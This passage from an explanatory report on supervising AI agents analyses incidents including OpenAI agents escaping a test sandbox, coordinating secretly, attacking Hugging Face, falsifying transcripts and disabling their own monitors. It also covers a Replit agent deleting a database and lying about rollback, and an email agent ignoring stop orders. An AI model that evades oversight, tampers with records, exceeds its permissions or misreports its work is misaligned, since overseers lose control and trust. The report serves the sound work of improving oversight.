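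| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

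Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The people who saw the warnings often lacked either the context to interpret them or a way to pass them on. OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June, but in a test of hacking ability, signs of hacking are easy to mistake for normal work. On 5 July the responders repaired the damage they could see. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had come across it eight days earlier. The agents had a new board running on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

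OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 7 and 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned other agents, which were getting into OpenAI's own network. It came eleven and a half days after agents had regained access to the internet and almost eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Without that separate intrusion, OpenAI might have found out about the attack even later.

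Containment also took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, but it later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI had tools that might have caught the attack earlier, but they did not cover this test. It used other AI models to monitor agents' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but mainly when employees used coding agents. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do. The test also lacked the automatic reviewer that checks risky commands in OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Without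 these safeguards, OpenAI relied on the isolation of the test environment to contain models that it was pushing to attack software.

### The terms of the outside investigation

This account of what OpenAI's staff saw and did comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked, as well as the message boards of May and the intrusion into OpenAI's network on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI requested the analysis and limited the dates it covered. The investigators give those dates as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later.

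They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they mark in the text. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, by their own estimate. They could not run the research model to see how it behaved.

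One could object that an investigation on these terms was not fully independent, and the investigators' own statement partly supports this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stand by their claims and conclusions. Such pressure seems more likely to have affected the report's tone and emphasis than its counts of agents and messages.

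### A group that no single record showed

Each agent left a transcript of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and many of the relevant transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. Someone who read an entire transcript would still have seen only one agent's part in a large joint project.

The investigators ran into this problem themselves, even though they already knew that the agents had cooperated. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The investigators could sort the messages by type but remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

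On the third visit, OpenAI gave the investigators a nearly complete set of transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. They could now match messages to senders, and they traced 99 of a random sample of 100 messages to a likely source. PHASEONE turned out to be part of an agent's name. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to it.

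Some behaviour makes sense only when an overseer looks at the whole group. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, so that others could learn from the outcome. In the volunteer's transcript, this might look like an ordinary crash. On 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Just afterwards, another agent warned the board to abandon a risky experiment. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment had caused the stops, but a chart of how many agents were stopping would have given an overseer a reason to look.

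What the shared service stored was an even clearer signal, and anyone watching it would have had good reason to investigate. The part that served as the main message board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and on a first inspection, fewer than 5% of the others looked like normal use. During the earlier wave of activity, responders had found a message board on the service on 27 June, but OpenAI didn't take the service offline until 5 July, after the agents had overloaded it.

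The board also grew too quickly for occasional checks. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On the morning of 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. A reviewer who had sampled the board the previous evening would have found a lot of cheating but few signs of an attack on another company.

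Layered summaries like those in OrchVis would not have solved this, because an orchestrator summarises the work it has assigned, and these agents had appointed their own coordinators. OpenAI did have information that could have helped overseers decide where to look. Only 22% of the tasks were unsolved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join when they had a larger allowance for reasoning. A monitor could therefore have concentrated on agents that had been working for a long time on tasks nobody had completed.

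Reading the records of a large group of agents requires AI, which adds another source of error. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the analysts but were not confident they would have detected any.

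### Records the agents could change

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contained falsified entries, which showed a command or result that differed from what had really happened. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the investigators' automatic search missed cases that they found in other ways. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a sufficiently good falsification might be undetectable.

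The agents were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. This does not make the records safer to rely on, because a line falsified to deceive a scorer also misleads human readers.

The two reports appear to disagree about how far the tampering reached. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs used by its scoring systems and monitors, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The logs and transcripts may be different records, but the investigators could not check because they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

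If an agent can get control of the software that reports what its commands did, its transcript is less trustworthy than the valve light at Three Mile Island, which misled the operators even though nobody had tampered with it. As with the pizza order in Magentic-UI, the best check was a source that the agents did not control.

In the incident, that source was Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored online, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

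OpenAI's security tool was more independent than the transcripts, but it was also exposed to the agents. Less than three hours after its alert on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the tool. OpenAI does not say whether they used those login details.

The agents' chains of thought proved more reliable than their records of actions. OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found no attempts to manipulate this reasoning. They are not sure why, but it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the models would have little reason to disguise them. Monitoring chains of thought is useful only as long as the models don't disguise them.

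### Agents that did not ask a person

The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person about the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried.

Agents often recognized in their writing that what they or others were doing was outside the task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, but it did not tell anyone at OpenAI what it had seen.

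The few agents that thought about reporting gave different reasons for not doing so. One thought it wasn't its job to report exposed login details. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some turned to the message board as the proper authority. One agent asked the board for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would amount to manipulating a real person. The agents had in effect built their own system of approval requests and vetoes that involved no humans.

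Requiring agents to escalate when uncertain would have helped little here, since many were quite sure they were going beyond their task. A clear channel for reporting problems might have helped the agents that saw no way to reach a person, but nobody has tested this on these models. The agents almost never tried to report problems, which suggests that such a channel can only supplement monitoring that works without their cooperation.

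### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. The monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

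The most important change for the people who receive these alerts may be that OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June the test carried on because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule the responders would presumably have had to pause it, because the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on controls that stop all tests of one kind at once.

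Other changes address the communication gap between the people who saw the message board and those who needed to know about it. OpenAI's new escalation rules will list unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger and specify who can decide to pause work or isolate a system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can read its whole transcript before deciding whether a person should step in. As described, these layers examine one model's activity at a time, so it is less clear what a responder will see of a group of agents.

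OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it developed the system. A replay also can't show what a person would have done with the alert.

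A case from September is better evidence, because it happened during real work. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. In July, agents had been online for more than eleven days before an alert led anyone to stop them. But the September case did not involve a large group of agents, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would now notice one.

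### Monitors that agents switched off

Two cases in October showed that agents can disable their own monitoring, a weakness that faster alerts do not fix. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it applied this instruction to the alerts. In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

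According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It suggests that the behavior may be harmless over-persistence, and it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. The practical result for an overseer is the same under either explanation, and the programmer who relied on the second agent's word was misinformed about what was being monitored.

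EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically. It also quotes a cybersecurity researcher who warns that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can disable it. OpenAI has since revised one of the checks on its coding agents and is trying to make monitors harder to remove.

OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. Such cases are hard to notice because a monitor that reports only problems looks the same when it is off as when everything is fine. One remedy is to have every monitor send a regular signal to a separate system that the agents cannot change. That system would alert a person whenever a signal stopped, so the person would not have to ask the agent whether a monitor was missing.

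## Stopping and undoing: Knight Capital, Replit and an e-mail agent

Noticing a fault helps only if someone can then stop the system and repair the damage. On 1 August 2012, senior staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, saw unexplained positions building up as soon as the stock market opened. The firm's software, which used no AI model, still kept trading by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

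Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the trouble began with an update to SMARS. In the days before 1 August, a technician failed to install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

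The eighth server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused Power Peg's old activation flag, a marker attached to certain orders, for the new function. Orders with the flag triggered the new code on the seven updated servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had originally stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the rest. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for the same customers.

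Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The refinery operators at Milford Haven had too many alarms to deal with, whereas Knight's staff received a useful warning by e-mail, where they did not look for alarms.

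### The correction that spread the fault

SMARS produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

The positions accumulated in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Senior staff could see them on the firm's main risk screen, but the screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Nothing linked the limit to the router, which kept trading after the account exceeded the limit. Some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm shut down automatically at a preset limit.

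The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight restored the previous version of its software, which is a common response to a faulty update and would have been sensible if the new code had been at fault. But the previous version had presumably been safe only because no orders carried the flag, and orders with the flag were still arriving.

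A display showing each server's code version and the number of orders entering and leaving it would probably have led staff to the eighth server. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. Staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for halting it and had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

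### A code freeze stated in words

Replit is a service on which people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, who founded a business community called SaaStr. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Developers call such a ban a *code freeze*.

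The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Replit's introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had invented its answer or did not know about the feature. Either is a reason not to ask the agent when trying to recover data. A user who believed the data was gone might have wasted time rebuilding it by hand. A list of restore points taken directly from the storage system would have shown whether the data could be restored.

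Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and developed a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code.

Separating the development and live databases is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because an agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete the live one, even if it misreads or ignores its instructions. Planning-only mode also protects users if Replit's software blocks the agent from making changes, but if the software only instructs the model to plan, the agent could still make changes, as it did during the code freeze.

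Replit's current interface also has a Stop button that interrupts the agent's work. According to Replit's *Message Queue*, queued messages wait until the agent finishes its current work unless the user moves them forward. If a user queues the word "stop" instead of pressing the button, the agent might therefore not receive it until after it has finished the work the user wanted to prevent.

### Stop messages from a phone

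Summer Yue directed alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she found that she could not use her phone to stop an AI agent. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a messaging app. She had asked it to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

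The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's real inbox was much larger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called *compaction*. In Yue's account, reproduced by Willison (2026), the size of the inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction.

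Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she terminated the agent there.

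The lost instruction explains why the agent began deleting, and OpenClaw's published code suggests why three orders to stop had no effect. Until *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* changed that code, a chat message ended a run only if it was the command "/stop" or consisted entirely of one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages met either condition. "STOP" alone would have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model as ordinary text.

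The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. Its tests still specified that "do not do that" should not stop a run, but the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), published within about two days of Yue's post, list that phrase too, so all three of her orders had become stop commands. Yue's name does not appear in the code change, and she may have been running a different version, so the link to her post is an inference, but coincidence seems unlikely.

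OpenClaw's settings determine how it handles an ordinary message. According to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the default is to let running tools finish and then show the message to the model before its next decision, so the model can read an order to stop and still continue. Other settings hold the message until the whole run is over, which is too late for an order to stop. If her version worked in either way, that would explain the screenshot.

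Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw had a plain "stop" command built in, and that she accepted she had made a rookie mistake. She seems too generous to the design in blaming herself. If a specialist in AI safety adds a word to "stop" in a panic, many other users surely will too.

Adding more stop phrases helps only up to a point. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 in English, and a message must still consist of one of them and nothing else. The list does not include "stop deleting my e-mail" or "wait", which was one of the original six. A stop button is much better because users don't have to guess a phrase. OpenClaw's browser interface had one, but Yue was using a messaging app.

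People also need to know whether a stop has worked. A delivery tick beside a chat message shows only that the message arrived. OpenClaw replies to "/stop" with the number of sub-agents, or helper agents, it has stopped.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin and Yue both relied on an instruction given in a conversation with a model. A model may follow such an instruction hundreds of times and then lose it in a summary, misread it or give more weight to something else. For the most important limits, Foster recommends enforced controls, which work outside the model. Knight's failure involved no model, but its position limit had the same weakness because it depended on a person to remember the figure and act on it.

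| Case | The limit as stated | A way to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No more than $2 million in the account | Block new orders once the account reaches the limit |
| Replit | No code changes without permission | Keep the agent away from the live database |
| OpenClaw | No action until told | Give the agent an account that can read mail but not move it |

With read-only access to her mail, Yue's agent would still have lost her instruction, but its commands to change the inbox would have failed.

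Enforced limits are less precise than instructions. A mail account can allow or forbid deletion, but it can't readily limit deletion to messages the owner won't miss. People will therefore keep giving agents instructions. An instruction may be enough if an agent that doesn't follow it would only leave an inbox badly sorted, but losing a live database is serious enough to justify the inconvenience of an enforced limit.

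Enforced controls can fail too. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through flaws in the software meant to isolate them. A permission prompt, another such control, protects only as well as the person answering it. But it is much easier to test whether a read-only account blocks deletions than whether a model will retain an instruction after a summary that nobody has seen yet.

### Stopping a network of services

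European law requires a way to interrupt high-risk AI systems, but in a network of services one button may not reach everything. If the owner of the coffee-machine firm halts the orchestrator, it assigns no new tasks. The purchasing service may still have orders to place, and the customer-mail service may have a batch of messages ready to send. A complete stop has five parts:

1. Halt the orchestrator.
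2. Cancel the work it has delegated, including tasks that haven't started and tasks that one agent has passed to another.
3. Revoke the credentials the services use, such as passwords, access tokens and payment authority.
4. Finish or abandon each action already in progress.
5. Record which actions finished, which never started and which are uncertain.

When a user stops a whole session, OpenClaw cancels the queued tasks before the active ones. In the reverse order, ending an active task could let a queued one start during the stop.

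Revoking credentials is valuable because it doesn't depend on every agent receiving and obeying a message. In OpenClaw, a task can continue after the user's phone or computer disconnects, so closing the app doesn't reliably stop it. But if someone withdraws the permission under which the task began, OpenClaw applies the withdrawal to later actions, including those of sub-agents. Revocation works less well on outside companies. For example, a supplier that has already accepted an order has no reason to check whether the purchasing service still has authority to buy. The owner also needs separate credentials for the repair work, or revoking the agents' credentials will lock her out too.

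Stopping an action halfway can create a new problem. If the owner stops the purchasing service after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it, the firm's records will show an unpaid bill, and the service may pay the bill again when she restarts it. It is usually safer to let a short step finish and stop before the next one. Some actions, such as a drone flight, can't simply stop, because the drone needs somewhere to land.

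Programs that an agent has left running in the background must be stopped separately. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to end them. That is reasonable in everyday use, but in an emergency the user again depends on the agent's cooperation.

After an emergency stop, a system should also stay stopped until a person restarts it. If an OpenClaw task stalls before the agent has replied, the software may try once to continue it automatically, with an instruction to the model not to repeat completed actions. This suits a stalled conversation, but the protection against repeating a payment is again an instruction to the model.

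The owner then needs a more detailed account of where everything stands than "All services stopped". A report such as "Purchasing: one order placed, two cancelled. Mail: 14 messages sent, 6 held, 1 uncertain" would show her what to repair first, provided that the figures came from the supplier and the mail server as well as from the agents.

### Twenty-four actions in four minutes

How much there is to repair depends on how fast the agent works and how long the stop takes. Suppose an agent takes 6 actions a minute, its owner needs 3 minutes to notice a problem, and the stop takes 1 minute to work. By then there are 24 actions to check and perhaps undo:

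actions to undo = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop) = 6 × (3 + 1) = 24

| What changes | Actions to undo |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| The stop works instantly | 18 |
| The owner notices after 1 minute | 12 |
| The agent works at half the speed | 12 |
| Four agents make the same mistake | 96 |

In this example, a perfect stop button would remove only a quarter of the damage, and faster detection would remove more. Yue, by contrast, had noticed the problem by 6:01 at the latest but lacked a control that worked. Senior staff at Knight also saw the positions at the opening, and the firm spent most of the 45 minutes finding the fault and stopping it.

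Mistakes take much longer to repair than to make. If each of the 24 actions takes 5 minutes to check and reverse, repairing four minutes of errors takes two hours. In a service ecosystem, each wrong action may also set off others. If each of the 24 leads other services to take two more, the owner has 72 actions to check, and she can find the other 48 only if the record links them to the first 24.

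### Four remedies and their limits

| Remedy | How it works | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Restores a saved earlier state | Effects outside the saved system |
| Delayed execution | Holds each action for a set time | Mistakes that nobody notices in that time |
| Separate test and production data | Lets the agent work on a copy | Mistakes that appear only with real data |
| Compensating transaction | Offsets a completed action with a new one | Losses to others, and information people have already read |

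A checkpoint saved Lemkin's data, but restoring one discards every change made since, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. That conversation may be the best record of what went wrong, so it is worth copying first. The checkpoint must also be older than the mistake. If the coffee-machine firm restores a copy made after the catalogue import, the copy will still contain the €14 price. The agent should have no access to the checkpoints, or it could delete them along with the data.

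Delay can prevent the need for repair. If every action in the example were held for 5 minutes, all 24 would still be waiting when the stop took effect, whereas 12 would have gone through with a hold of 2 minutes. The stop must also cancel the waiting actions, or they will take effect one by one after everyone thinks the problem is over. Other services must treat a held action as not yet done, or the invoicing service could bill a café for parts the firm never ordered. Delay is no use in systems whose purpose is speed, such as Knight's router.

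Keeping test data separate from real data would have protected Lemkin. Yue did use a separate test inbox, and the agent behaved well in it for weeks, but the inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the failure. A test copy needs to resemble the real data in size as well as content. Test data can also end up in live use. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk ran a weekend test and then mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not examine more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, and ten months later those controls failed to stop another set of them.

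When engineers can't delete an action that has already taken effect, they use a compensating transaction, such as a refund to offset a payment or a credit note to offset an invoice. The result may still be far from the original position. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at the prices then available. Its trades had also helped to move the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and its later sales did not compensate some other investors who had received worse prices as a result.

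The coffee-machine firm's hardest mistake to repair is confirming the wrong price to two cafés. If they hold the firm to €17.50, it will lose €122.50 on each valve. The most useful remedy for e-mails that quote a price is to delay them, perhaps by ten minutes, and show each one on the owner's screen with the new price beside the last one the firm charged. This will help only if she looks at the screen during the delay.

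## How developers and scientists supervise agents at work

An owner who has ten minutes to review an agent's outgoing e-mail may not do so. Experiments and incident reports provide little evidence about how people supervise agents in their ordinary work, so a few researchers have asked them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents for work at least several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

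Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers at other companies were reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements, but the five who took part described similar experiences. The researchers did not watch anyone work or inspect any code, so the study relies on practised users' own accounts and cannot show how many mistakes they let through.

### Oversight before and after the work

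Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four kinds of oversight work, partly because they asked developers separately about the time before, during and after an agent's run.

*Control set in advance* means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly improved a file of standing instructions. Others accepted the default settings. One used an agent that a different team had set up, and did not think their own team had chosen the model.

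*Planning with the agent* means agreeing on a design, splitting the job into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines by hand. One developer learned to do this after an agent left to work alone would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. It is hard to know how much to spell out. In another developer's example, an agent given the description of a trip from X to Y with a break at T may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted one that lets the user set the length of the stop.

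Real-time monitoring was rare. Most of the developers did not deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked mainly skimmed. Developers suspected trouble when a run took unusually long or a conversation had lasted many turns. Stepping in did not always help. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't correct it, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

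Short tasks probably explain much of this. On production software, the developers usually gave agents small jobs, which one developer said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Watching a 40-second task has little advantage over reading the result. A few let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes, and the longest runs in Claude Code have since passed 45 minutes, so the finding may already be out of date. It also fits poorly with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which over half of the developers said they watched the agent's output, though some of them may have been describing the same skimming.

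Developers discussed *later review* most. How strictly they reviewed code depended on how it would be used. One approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time working out how to change even a font size. Developers also had to restart the review after every correction, since the agent might have altered other parts of the code while making it.

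### Four shortcuts in reviewing code

Agents produce more code than developers want to read, and the interviews revealed four ways of reading less.

| Shortcut | What developers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the plan | Check the plan and the outcome, but not the steps between | A good plan badly carried out |
| Trust the tests | Read the test results instead of the code | Anything the tests don't cover |
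| Skim | Glance at the names and inputs of functions, or at the agent's summary | Errors inside a function, or a false summary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accept its use of tools the developer doesn't know | Errors that only an expert would recognise |

The first two proved weak in experiments by He and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues, where good plans led to wrong results and defective code passed its checks.

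One developer argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement, nobody would need to read the code. That condition is hard to meet, especially when the agent also writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test meant to expose it. At the coffee-machine firm, a test checking that each invoice equals the recorded cost plus 25% would have passed, because €17.50 is exactly that amount.

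The fourth shortcut is the hardest to replace with more effort. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and every line looked right to him. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents' answers helps if they tend to make different mistakes, but two purchasing agents reading the same supplier record would both have reported €14.

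One researcher initially saw the shortcuts as risky, while another saw them as a way of coping. They came to see the shortcuts as imperfect but necessary. That seems to describe accurately why developers use them. But an employer deciding which shortcuts to permit would need to know how many defects each one lets through, which interviews can't show.

### One fly in place of the group

Scientists have an additional reason to check how an agent reached its result, because other researchers will trust a finding only if the method was sound. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed routine laboratory tasks. They ran each task under fixed conditions and examined the results and records afterwards. Because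 they were testing the agents, they had more reason to look for mistakes than a scientist who simply needs an answer.

One task used video of fruit flies filmed while a small light went on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group.

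The agent's answer fell within the allowed margin of error, so it counted as correct. The team discovered only by examining how the agent had worked that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The answer could not reveal the fault. Suppose, for example, that five flies speed up by 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 5, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 5. If it had picked the first or last fly, it would have been badly wrong. Repeating the task with other flies would expose the shortcut without anyone reading a trace. If one fly's result is within the accepted margin of the group average a third of the time, an agent using this shortcut would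 pass on five groups only once in 243 attempts (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). However, the team would need to know the right answer for all five groups, and users rarely know it for even one.

Reading the record of agents' messages can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

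### A plot and a prompt

Passi and Singh use "monitoring" for laboratory checks that did not involve watching an agent live. Ryo used a simple plot to check whether an analysis still made sense. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so lines showing their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling began.

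This is a good check because it is quick and depends on how flies walk, not on the agent's account of its work. It still misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame and still produce a plausible plot.

*Steering* meant deciding how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, while a detailed one risked giving away the solution, so that the test would measure only whether the agent could assemble it. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Someone who just wants a correct result has no reason to withhold the method, but they have to know it and spend time writing it down.

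Even a clear limit may not hold if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI tested. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### What builders and employers could change

Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents focus on letting users intervene, but neglect what users need to know and observe first. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They want builders to explain how each setting changes the agent's behaviour, and to let users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning behind it. They also recommend adapting the display to the user. An expert on a high-stakes task might need detailed records of every tool the agent used, while a beginner might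 need alerts and short summaries.

Linking each requirement to its supporting evidence has shown mixed results. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this, people seemed to work faster but found no more of the wrong answers. Simplified summaries for beginners also carry a risk, because beginners are the least likely to notice when a summary is wrong.

Before adopting an agent, an employer should secure access to the logs it would need after an incident and the right to an independent assessment. It should decide who may halt the agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and count that work as part of the person's job. It should also define incidents broadly enough to include unsound methods, because a narrower definition would exclude the case of the single fly, which harmed nobody and produced an acceptable number.

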